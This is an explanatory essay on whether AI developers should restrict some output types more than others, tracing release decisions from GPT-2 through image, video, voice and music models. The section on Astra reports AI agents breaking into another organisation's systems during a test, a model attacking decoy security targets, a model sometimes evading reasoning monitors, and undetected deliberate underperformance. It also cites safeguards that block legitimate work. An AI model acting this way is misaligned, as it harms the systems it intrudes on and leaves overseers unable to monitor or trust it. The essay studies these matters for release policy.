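# Should AI developers be more cautious about releasing some types of output than others?

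## What a release decision involves and why output type might matter

Generative AI models produce text, pictures, video, speech or music on request. The companies that build them have to decide who may use each model, for what, and how soon. They have made different decisions for different kinds of output. Anyone can download some models, only approved customers can use others, and a few are never released. These differences may reflect how dangerous each kind of output is, who could sue over it, or both.

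OpenAI restricts some synthetic voices more than others. Any customer of its API (application programming interface, the channel through which other companies' software calls a model) can create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent. Only customers that OpenAI has approved can create one from a recording of a person, and that person must also record a statement of consent. Both kinds of voice work with the same model, but only the second is meant to sound like a particular person. This distinction within one output type is hard to fit into a simple ranking in which voice is riskier than text, or video riskier than voice.

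Researchers call the kind of output a model produces its modality. The main modalities are text (which includes computer code), images, video, voice, and other sound such as music. Release caution is how much a developer limits who can use a model, for what purposes, and how soon.

Most AI models used to produce one type of output, such as text or images, but increasingly a single model produces several. Gemini Omni Flash produces video with sound, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), and Google says in *Introducing Gemini Omni* that image and audio output will come later. Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) describes a single neural network that generates text, images and video, and also controls robots. The developer of a model like this has to make a release decision for each ability, as Google did with Gemini Omni Flash. The model can change what a person in a video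 is heard to say, but Google DeepMind is restricting that ability for now, while the rest of the model is on general sale.

### From closed models to open weights

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted access into six levels, using systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Examples, as first released |
|---|---|---|
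| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | Gopher (text, DeepMind); Imagen (images, Google) |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens in steps, with time between them to study the effects | GPT-2 (text, OpenAI); Stable Diffusion (images, Stability AI) |
| Hosted | A website or app that passes requests to the developer's servers | Midjourney (images) |
| Cloud or API | Requests from the customer's own software, sometimes with extra training | GPT-3 (text, OpenAI) |
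| Downloadable | The model itself, but not every component behind it | OPT-175B (text, Meta) |
| Fully open | The model, its training data, code and documentation | GPT-J (text, EleutherAI); BLOOM (text, BigScience) |

Of the levels of release, staged release depends most on things going to plan. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms between releases. Stability AI meant to do something similar with Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering it first on a hosted service, but the model leaked 12 days later.

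Text and image models are both at the closed end of the table. Solaiman found that large companies had moved towards closed releases across modalities, and that the most open systems tended to come from smaller organisations founded on openness. The kind of organisation therefore seems to predict access better than the kind of output does. This evidence is rough, though, because Solaiman placed all systems on the timeline as equals, there being "no standard means to compare capabilities across modalities". The same problem affects any comparison between output types. A company that releases its text model but withholds its video model may do so because video is more dangerous, or because that particular video model is better at its task.

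The biggest step in widening access to a model is from offering it through an API to letting people download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer who publishes them, a practice known as open weights, cannot take back existing copies and by default cannot see how people use them. Users can also remove the developer's safeguards with further training. For this reason, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to start with restricted access and publish weights only after enough time has passed without substantial harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise treats the choice of release channel as especially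 important, because nobody can recall published weights.

That choice now has higher stakes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests before the August 2025 release of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on hands-on biology knowledge relevant to weapons.

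People who are allowed to download a model may not be able to use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates the two, and adds resourcing, usability and utility to the factors that determine who has access. Output type makes a practical difference here. Solaiman pointed out that ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to support large models, whereas Kapoor and colleagues noted that many prominent image generators ran on an iPhone or a MacBook. In those years, a downloaded image model was much easier to run than a language model the size of OPT-175B.

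### What can go wrong

Three kinds of harm come up in arguments about release, and people often run them together.

The most familiar risk is deliberate misuse, where someone uses a model to do something they know will hurt someone. The output can do harm without fooling anyone. A student who makes a sexual image of a classmate has harmed that classmate even if every viewer knows the picture is fake.

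Deception of an audience occurs when people mistake synthetic material for real material. It can happen without anyone intending to deceive, as when a clip made as a joke loses its caption and people share it as news.

Societal disruption is harm spread across markets, jobs or information channels, with no single victim. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes how allegations that a video was fake helped to justify a coup in Gabon. This required no synthetic media, because the existence of the technology made the allegations easier to believe. Ovadya and Whittlestone suspect that such indirect harms are harder to foresee than a scam and may matter more in the long run.

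A single case can involve several kinds of harm. A caller who clones a woman's voice to get money from her father is misusing the technology to deceive him, and if enough people do this, nobody will trust phone calls. Distinguishing the harms is still useful because they need different remedies. A consent check can stop a customer from cloning a stranger's voice, but it can't stop one from generating a hundred thousand songs in voices that belong to no one.

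How much of any harm should count against a particular release? Kapoor and colleagues answer with marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. A language model that recites facts about a pathogen adds little if the same facts are on Wikipedia. An image model that users can adapt to produce sexual pictures of one specific person adds a lot, because an amateur with Photoshop could not easily do the same. (The biology half of that comparison was a judgement about the models of early 2024, and it has aged faster than the other half.)

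Legal exposure is separate from danger and covers the lawsuits, fines and damages that a developer could face for training or releasing a model. Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, the developer guide to a later version of the model, contains a possible example. Customers can upload and edit videos, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A doctored video does the same damage wherever it is made, so danger alone is a poor explanation for a regional limit. Laws do differ between regions, but Google gives no reason for the limit, and the cause could be more routine, such as an unfinished compliance review.

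### Why output type might matter

One argument for treating output types differently is that realism may make false information more believable. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people seemed particularly susceptible to false information in video. It suggests that people judge a message partly by how easy it is to take in, so a smooth picture and clean sound make it more credible, while small visual glitches put viewers on guard. If that is right, each technical improvement removes a warning sign, and video has more of these signs to remove than text does.

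Output type might also matter because people use faces and voices to tell who they are dealing with. Unlike the name on a forged letter, a forged voice imitates something the listener has spent years learning to recognise. OpenAI's two routes to a custom voice and Google's decision to hold back speech editing both involve this link between voice and identity.

Output types also differ in how much time they give people to check a message. Someone who receives a suspicious email can leave it for an hour and ask a colleague, but someone on a phone call is expected to respond right away. Synthetic callers have become fast enough to exploit this. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, from September 2026, describes a model that listens and speaks at the same time and works over telephone lines.

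Ease of checking and the number of people affected, however, are if anything reasons for more caution about text. Journalists can examine and debunk a fake video of a politician, but ten thousand invented comments, each slightly different, give them no single item to examine. In *The Verification Crisis*, a survey by Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), one AI researcher called personalised one-to-one persuasion through text a bigger threat to democracy than a fake video. Respondents generally worried about "synthetic consensus", the false impression that many people hold some opinion.

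That survey also gives the nearest thing to an expert ranking of modalities. Loth and colleagues asked 21 specialists, mostly European, to rate the threat from each on a scale of 1 to 7. Deepfake video averaged 6.4, text 6.1, voice cloning 5.9 and images 5.8. Music was not on the list. The order deserves little weight, because the averages span only 0.6 of a point, and the researchers recruited partly through personal referral and did not prioritise significance tests. The question's wording is a bigger problem than the sample. A score of 7 meant a severe risk to "information integrity", so a respondent who thought mainly of sexual images had no obvious way to register that concern. Images came last here, but sexual images of specific people are the clearest case of marginal risk in Kapoor and colleagues' analysis. The ranking therefore depends on which harm respondents are asked about.

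### Why it might not

The main objection to treating output types differently is that people who want to do harm can switch between them. A fraudster can send an email, place a call or appear on a video conference, so closing one route leaves the others open. Output types are also often used together, as when a language model writes the script that a cloned voice reads out. Ovadya and Whittlestone call a more general form of this the composition problem, in which two pieces of research that look harmless separately become dangerous in combination.

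*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces how sexual imagery made without consent spread with image generators after 2022, and finds that video generators are following a similar path. The sexual AI video shared online comes disproportionately from a handful of models, including Wan 2.x, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video, and a few distribution sites carry most of the variants. The paper places much of the responsibility on developers' choices, such as training photorealistic models without effectively filtering out sexual material. Two video models can therefore carry very different risks depending on how they were developed, and a rule that treated all video models alike would miss that difference.

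Solaiman does observe that threat modelling (working out who might attack, and how) has to differ by modality. That seems right, and it is compatible with the objection. A developer needs different tests for generated speech than for code, but it doesn't follow that one of them always deserves a later or narrower release.

### Two explanations, and the evidence for each

The simplest explanation of current practice is that developers are more cautious about riskier types of output. If so, we should expect the tightest limits on releases that add most to the harm people can do, whether or not the victims could afford a lawyer. We should also expect the limits to be much the same in every country and to loosen when a safeguard proves to work.

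The rival explanation is that developers are more cautious about output that exposes them to greater legal risk. If so, the tightest limits would protect those who could sue, such as a recognisable actor or a record company, and would differ between countries. Developers would show little caution about harm spread thinly over millions of people, however large the total.

Concern about danger and concern about liability often lead to the same restrictions. A cloned voice can ruin its victim and also get the developer sued, so a limit on voice cloning doesn't show which concern is behind it. Outputs that are dangerous but carry little legal risk, or the reverse, are more informative. Developers can have other motives too. Solaiman notes that companies also withhold parts of their systems to stay ahead of competitors, and a company that does this may prefer to give safety as the reason.

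Developers' own statements are the natural place to start, and they show which reasons a company was willing to give in public. Experiments that present the same message in different formats are the clearest way to learn whether format itself changes what people believe, though volunteers in a study may not react as a frightened parent would on the phone.

Records of misuse show that harm has happened, but they are a poor guide to how much. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a review of the risks of image generators, acknowledges that public documents cannot reveal undetected private abuse or its prevalence, and that reports of hoaxes rarely confirm which model made the picture. A lack of recorded misuse is also weak evidence that a technique is safe. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a path from capability to harm in which criminals must first hear of a technique, then find a way to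 use it, then find it worthwhile. When they wrote, Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years, and its lack of victims had more to do with the absence of an easy-to-use product than with the method being harmless.

Market data can reveal harm that is spread so thinly that no one complains, although AI is seldom the only thing changing in a market. Tests of safeguards show whether a limit has any effect once it is in place. Statutes and court rulings show what a developer could lose, but not whether fear of that loss drove its decision. The best available way to check is to compare releases that are equally dangerous but subject to different laws.

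## Developers' stated reasons for text, image and video models

Developers that hold a model back usually publish an explanation, but few include all the useful details: the harm they are concerned about, their evidence, the restriction they chose, and what has to change before more people get access. OpenAI gave one of the fullest explanations for GPT-2, a text model it released in stages in 2019.

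### GPT-2 and the fear of fake news

GPT-2 could continue a passage of text in coherent paragraphs. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive posts on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI responded. Solaiman, who later drew up the six levels of access, worked there at the time. The company had built the model in four sizes, measured in parameters (another word for weights). It published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, immediately, followed by the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

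Larger versions wrote more reliably, so OpenAI wanted to study a weaker one in use before deciding about a stronger one. The gaps between releases would also give other researchers time to work on countermeasures, and the public time to become a little more suspicious of what it read. OpenAI seems to have arrived at this plan partly after its initial decision. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that the company at first simply withheld the full model, and revised its position to a "staged release" only in May.

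During the waiting time, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested how credible people found news stories written by GPT-2. They gave three sizes of the model the opening of a real *New York Times* article and had each write 20 continuations. They then picked the three or four most readable from each set and asked people to judge them. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The figure was around 75% for the two larger versions, statistically similar to that for real *New York Times* articles.

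Those figures apply to a propagandist willing to discard most of the model's output, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study that replaced human selection with an automatic filter. Many participants who noticed errors explained them away and based their rating on whether the story seemed plausible. Increasing the model's size from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters also made less difference than the previous increase, which weakened the case for withholding the largest version.

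Work on detection was less conclusive. A simple program based on word frequencies could distinguish the smallest model's writing from human writing 88% of the time, but the largest model's only 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger detector, which OpenAI built on another language model, RoBERTa, reached about 95%. It needed roughly 70 words to pass 90%, so it could easily miss a short social media post. Another method, which used GPT-2 to recognise its own writing, scored between 83% and 85%, but only 76% after the researchers trained the generator further on Amazon reviews. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that they could not say much about automated detection in the short run, and expected platforms to keep relying on other signs of abuse, such as many accounts posting from one address.

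OpenAI also monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse but no sign of them writing code for it, and the discussion had faded by May. The company attributed the early interest to press coverage of its announcement. It acknowledged that this monitoring would miss the groups best able to misuse the model, such as those working for governments, because they don't plan in public.

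OpenAI never set a numerical test for releasing the full model. In November it cited the lack of observed misuse, the useful things people had built, and what it had learned from its research partners. It also conceded that it could no longer prevent a determined group from building the large model, because it had already described the model and published the small version.

Critics had been questioning OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 for months. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that a staged release was not particularly useful because the work was "very easily replicable". By then Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, had helped recreate the model and publish the result. Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best available tools for detecting their own output.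 Others dismissed the staged release as a publicity stunt.

The copying objection is strong against restricting GPT-2. A restriction that outsiders can undo within months prevents only the harm that would have occurred in those months, and OpenAI saw almost none. The objection doesn't automatically apply to a model that is much harder to build. Huyen also allowed that the episode might set a useful precedent. That was part of the aim for Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who said the field needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research.

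### From fake news to cyberattacks

Seven years later, OpenAI was again slowing the release of a model that writes text, for a different reason. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. "Critical" is a term from the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy built around levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, at which it requires stronger safeguards.

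On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

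The evidence came from automated and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have been trained on the answers, so the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a web file.

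Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to general users with extra safeguards, but limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its rules), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one in twelve still got past the model itself, OpenAI added separate programs that monitor for abuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards can wrongly block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

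OpenAI gave a further reason, which would not have applied to GPT-2, that the model might do damage without anyone asking it to. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had previously broken into another organisation's systems while taking a hacking test. The company then built decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when its assigned task was too hard. In tests that simulated the original conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach the decoys 56% of the time, while Astra never tried.

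That result is encouraging, but OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the programs that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient.

Outsiders can assess the Astra decision more easily than the GPT-2 decision, because OpenAI defined the threshold before it announced that the model had met it. OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were good enough is harder to check, because the company ran much of the testing, interpreted the results and decided when to sell the product.

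Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given similar reasons. It had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but limited them to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that this lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

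The objection to GPT-2's release applies here too, since competitors caught up within months. But a few months matter more in this case, because a defender who gets the model first can find and fix flaws before an attacker has the same tool. With GPT-2, nobody could fix the public's willingness to believe a plausible news story. Giving defenders early access also partly addresses Cohen's complaint that withholding a model holds back countermeasures.

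Anthropic's next restriction covered more than one model. On 30 November 2026 Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the explanation that these classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The quoted passage gives no figure for that standard, so an outsider would struggle to tell when Anthropic had met it.

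In the same essay, Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. This separate pause postpones the making of a new model rather than limiting who can use finished ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage that gives different reasons for this delay, namely better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend.

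Developers also cite biological weapons, though with less public detail. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. According to Constantin, Amodei has also said that Anthropic blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons, and that rivals use the strictness of its biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

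Between 2019 and 2026, the danger shifted from what readers might believe to, mainly, what a model's output lets someone do. An attack on a computer network, for example, doesn't depend on anyone believing anything. *Path to Astra* does not list fake news among its reasons for restricting Astra. Fake news and attack code are both usually classified as text, so any ranking of output types would have had to either move text as models improved or rank code and essays separately.

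### Three image models, three levels of access

Image developers faced a similar decision in 2022 and reached very different answers within a few months of each other.

In April 2022, OpenAI gave a limited number of trusted users access to its image generator, DALL·E 2. By 18 May they had made more than three million images, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced that the company would admit up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. OpenAI opened a wider trial in July. Its *DALL·E 2* product page explains that the company added users as it learned more about the model's limits and grew more confident in its safety systems.

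OpenAI warned in a document on the model's risks, quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, that even a harmless preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies". A waiting list does not prevent this, because competitors can still see the pictures and OpenAI cannot control what they build in response.

The preview also gave OpenAI time to work on bias. The company used preview users' experience to improve its safety systems, and it introduced a technique for prompts such as "firefighter" that specify neither race nor gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the company applied the technique. The evaluation was internal, but this is a clear example of a staged release leading to a specific change.

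OpenAI gave GPT-3, an earlier text model, to vetted companies for commercial use while scholars were still examining it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a researcher on OpenAI's policy team, later told the journalist who wrote the article in the AI Incident Database that this order might need to change for future models. OpenAI may therefore have released DALL-E 2 more slowly because of what it learned from GPT-3, rather than because it considered images more dangerous than text.

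Its other precautions included removing sexual material from the training data, hiring outside testers, and filtering both prompts and finished pictures, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse*. The blocked prompts included those that named celebrities. Blocking these fits either explanation of release caution, because celebrities are well placed to sue and are also the people whose faces an image model is most likely to have learned. Researchers later got some sexual content past the filters, though *Video Deepfake Abuse* found no evidence of anyone using DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual pictures of particular people.

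Google did not release its competing model, Imagen. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) described its realism as unprecedented, and human raters in Google's comparisons preferred its pictures to DALL-E 2's. The team was concerned about harassment and misinformation. Google Research's project page states that the company published neither the code nor a public demonstration because of the risk of misuse.

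Google's other reason was that Imagen interpreted users' words with a language model trained on unfiltered web text. Imagen therefore "inherits the social biases and limitations of large language models", according to the statement that 9to5Google quotes. Because Imagen might have absorbed harmful stereotypes, Google would not open it to the public "without further safeguards in place". Google thus withheld an image model partly because of a weakness in its text component, which complicates any scheme that assesses output types separately.

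The statement did not specify which "further safeguards" would be enough for Imagen to be released. Google Research acknowledged that keeping the model private prevented outsiders from auditing it, and promised to look for a way to balance outside scrutiny against the risks of unrestricted access.

In August 2022, after a trial, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0 with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* points out that anyone who downloaded the model could switch the filter off, and that a licence is almost impossible to enforce against someone running a model at home. Stability AI did not publicly report testing whether people could use the model to make sexual images of others without their consent. The training data contained a substantial amount of sexual material, including images of child abuse.

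Stability AI changed course in November with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it trained on data filtered to remove adult content. Users interested in such content complained and largely avoided the new version. On Civitai, a site where people share models and pictures, searches for sexual images returned more than 179,000 results for the first generation, 128 for the second, and more than 300,000 for SDXL, which the company released in July 2023. *Video Deepfake Abuse* infers that the company had gone back to training on sexual material, though SDXL's technical report gave no details about it. Changes in the models' design or in users' tastes could explain some of the difference, but it is very large, and all three were open-weight image models from the same company.

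With its later image models, OpenAI moved from a waiting list towards controls on requests. The *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from October 2023, describes ChatGPT refusing to write prompts for some pictures and separate classifiers checking what users typed. By 4 November 2026, OpenAI was launching an image model, Images 2.6, as an ordinary product update across ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and the API. It advertised faster generation, more precise editing and the ability to make GIFs.

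OpenAI launched Images 2.6 two months after reserving part of Astra for approved defenders. If the company restricted models according to how realistic their output looked, the image model should have had the narrower release. The comparison is imperfect because Images 2.6 was a modest upgrade to an existing product, while Astra was a large step up in ability. It still suggests that OpenAI responds more to new abilities than to output type.

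### What open-weight video developers report

Developers of downloadable video models have often given no reasons, at least about sexual deepfakes. *Video Deepfake Abuse* searched the technical documents and licences of ten popular families of open-weight video models for any mention of five precautions. The researchers also wrote to all the developers and received one brief reply.

| Precaution against sexual deepfakes | Models whose developers mention it |
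|---|---|
| Filtering sexual material from training data | 2 of 10 (Wan 2.x, in one sentence; CogVideoX, by email only) |
| Further training to suppress the ability, or to make it hard to restore | 0 of 10 |
| Testing whether the model can produce sexual content | 2 of 10 (Cosmos, in at least a paragraph; CogVideoX, by email only) |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| A ban on non-consensual sexual imagery in the licence | 5 of 10 |

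The most common precaution does the least to stop a user who has already downloaded the model. None of the developers reported retraining their model on sexual material to see how quickly it learns, which is the most important test for open weights. The documents for LTX-Video, SeedVR2, CogVideoX and Mochi 1 mention none of the five precautions.

Some developers may have done more than they wrote down, and the search covered only documents in English. What developers report is also a poor guide to how people use their models. Two sections of Stable Video Diffusion's licence forbade non-consensual sexual imagery, yet the model accounted for 46% of search results for the ten models in three sexual forums on Reddit, against 24% in three general ones. Mochi 1's developer reported nothing, and the model accounted for 0.2% of results in the sexual forums and 4% in the general ones. Alibaba stated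 that it had systematically filtered inappropriate content from Wan's data, but Wan became one of the models people most often used to make sexual video. Without knowing what Alibaba removed, nobody outside the company can tell whether its filter was weak or users retrained the model to get around it.

In 2019, OpenAI spent nine months studying a text model and found almost no misuse. The video developers, by contrast, published their models after people had already misused image generators, and most said little or nothing about it. Caution in these cases depended much more on the developer than on how harmful the output could be. Hosted generators such as OpenAI's Sora 2 are a separate case because a company can change the rules on its own servers. But people misused xAI's Grok to make sexual images in late 2025, which showed that a developer can keep a model closed and still fail to control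 it.

### How far to believe a stated reason

A company's reason for restricting a model may be sincere, and the disadvantages it accepts are some evidence of that, since a company interested only in appearances could find easier ways to look responsible. Anthropic kept Mythos from most customers for four months while competitors were catching up. OpenAI knowingly gave Astra's customers safeguards that would interrupt legitimate work.

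Restraint can also be good for business. Amodei announced the November delays less than two weeks after Anthropic went public. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when trading opened. The rise doesn't show why Anthropic acted, and the company could not have been sure of it. But the rise does seem to weaken the usual assumption that a delay must hurt the developer. Amodei openly argues that responsible practices help a company to recruit, and sometimes to win customers, and that rivals copy them for this reason. If he is right, the safety and commercial motives support each other, and an outsider can't separate them by asking whether the company benefited.

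Other reasons are true but incomplete. OpenAI's fear of fake news may have been genuine in 2019, but Clark's remarks show that it also wanted to set a precedent, which it could do even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. The most important omission here is legal risk. *Path to Astra* unsurprisingly mentions neither lawsuits nor competitors. A company that publicly attributed a restriction to fear of being sued would be helping the people who might sue it.

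A stated reason is easier to believe when it commits the developer to something others can check later. The decisions below vary a good deal in how much they offer to check, and nearly all are vaguest about the conditions for wider access.

| Decision | Harm named | Evidence cited | Restriction chosen | Condition for wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, text (OpenAI, 2019) | Fake news, impersonation, automated abuse | Studies of credibility and detection; monitoring of forums | Four sizes over nine months | Little sign of misuse; no numerical test |
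| DALL-E 2, images (OpenAI, 2022) | Biased images; encouraging others to invest in the technology | Experience of early users | Trusted users, then a waiting list | OpenAI's confidence in its safety systems |
| Imagen, images (Google, 2022) | Harassment, misinformation, stereotypes | Unfiltered web text behind its language component | No code or public demonstration | "Further safeguards" |
| Stable Diffusion 1.0, images (Stability AI, 2022) | Sexual content, to judge by its filter | A trial before release; no public report of tests for sexual deepfakes | Licence and a removable filter | None, since anyone could download it |
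| Ten open-weight video models (2023–2025) | Non-consensual sexual imagery, in five licences | Tests for sexual content on two models | Mostly licence terms | None, since anyone could download them |
| Mythos-class models, text and code (Anthropic, 2026) | Cyberattacks | Not stated in Amodei's October account | Cyber-defence partners only, for four months | Stronger cyber safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, text and code (OpenAI, 2026) | Cyberattacks, by users or by the model itself | Hacking tests, expert assessments, decoy targets | Advanced cyber abilities for approved testers only | Expansion to defenders through Daybreak Blue |
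| New frontier models (Anthropic, November 2026) | Misuse of more capable models | Anthropic's finding that its classifiers fell short | Pause in general release | Better misuse classifiers |

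## Developers' stated reasons for voice, sound and music models

Nearly all developers of voice models cite the risk that someone will use the model to impersonate a real person, but the access they offer ranges from a free download to none at all. Music developers worry more about copying other people's creative work. Both groups cite very little measured harm.

### OpenAI's Voice Engine

OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022. The model uses a 15-second recording of someone speaking to read text aloud in that person's voice. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model needs no extra training for each new speaker. It starts with random noise and removes it in steps until the sound closely matches how the person in the recording would read the text.

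At first, OpenAI used this ability only to copy the voices of people it had hired. In September 2023, Voice Engine began providing ChatGPT's spoken replies, using the voices of professional actors. In November, OpenAI offered other developers six preset synthetic voices, each based on a 15-second sample from an actor. The model could copy almost anyone's voice, so the safeguard was that customers could not give it a recording.

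OpenAI began testing custom voices privately with a few partners in late 2023 and announced the preview in March 2024. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island used the model to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, working from the audio of a video she had recorded for a school project. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) nevertheless describes "serious risks" in generating speech that resembles real people, especially in an election year. Its evidence for these risks is essentially the model's ability to imitate voices, as it cites no cases of fraud or experiments with listeners.

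OpenAI required its partners to get explicit, informed consent from each speaker and to tell audiences that the voice was synthetic. Partners could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used it.

OpenAI was more specific than most developers about what would have to happen before wider access. It said that any company releasing the technology broadly should check that speakers are knowingly adding their voices, and should use a "no-go voice list" to detect and block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. The company left open whether it would ever release the technology widely.

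By October 2026, custom voices were an ordinary part of OpenAI's API. To copy a recorded voice, approved customers must supply two recordings of the same person. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence of consent in one of 16 languages, and the upload fails if the wording is changed. The second is a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to copy, which the system rejects if the two speakers don't match. Each organisation can create up to 20 voices from recordings and up to 100 from written descriptions.

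These rules include the speaker check that OpenAI called for in 2024, but its guide for customers doesn't mention a no-go list. OpenAI does tell anyone describing a voice in words not to ask for a named person or a fictional character, but it relies on them to comply. Because the consent sentence is public and the same for everyone, a fraudster could also try to fake a recording of the victim reading it with another cloning tool. That may be one reason OpenAI still vets customers, but in the guide it tells them to contact its sales team without explaining what makes them eligible.

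### Preset voices and the block on singing in GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, processes text, images and sound in a single neural network. The user's speech is part of its input, so it has a voice to copy even if nobody uploads a sample. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that during testing the model occasionally began speaking in the user's voice without being asked.

OpenAI named two harms, fraud through impersonation and the spread of false information. It recruited more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, and then restricted GPT-4o to preset voices made with actors. It trained the model to keep to the chosen voice and added an output classifier, a separate program that checks the audio as the model speaks and stops the model if the voice changes.

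OpenAI reported a recall of 1.0 for this classifier, meaning that it caught all real deviations, both in English and in other languages. Its reported precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. Roughly one alarm in 20 to 25 was therefore false and ended a conversation unnecessarily.

Those are good results, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the perfect score applies to "meaningful" deviations, a word that leaves room for judgement. Precision also depends on how many deviations a test contains, which the card doesn't give. The model rarely deviates from its preset voice in everyday use, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of alarms than in the tests.

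OpenAI restricted music because of copyright, which the GPT-4o system card treats separately from impersonation. The company trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted material, built filters to block any output containing music, and told the model not to sing during the first limited trial of its new voice mode. It published no precision or recall figures for the music filters, saying only that it intended to track how well they worked.

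Copyright can explain OpenAI's complete ban on singing, because a model trained on many recordings might reproduce one. The fear of fraud can't explain it, since a song in an approved actor's voice doesn't impersonate anyone. Companies seldom give legal risk as a reason for a restriction, but OpenAI came close to doing so for this ban.

The same card contains a rare explicit claim that output type matters. OpenAI blocked erotic and violent speech because it might be "more evocative or harmful" than the same words in writing. This is plausible, but the card reports no test of it. Some outside testers also feared that false information would be more persuasive when spoken, but OpenAI rated the model's voice a lower risk than its text after running its own persuasion tests.

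### Voicebox and VALL-E 2

Two other large companies built voice-cloning models and kept them private. Meta announced one of them, Voicebox, in June 2023, nine months before OpenAI's preview. It could match the style of a voice from two seconds of audio, read text in six languages, and replace misspoken words in a recording.

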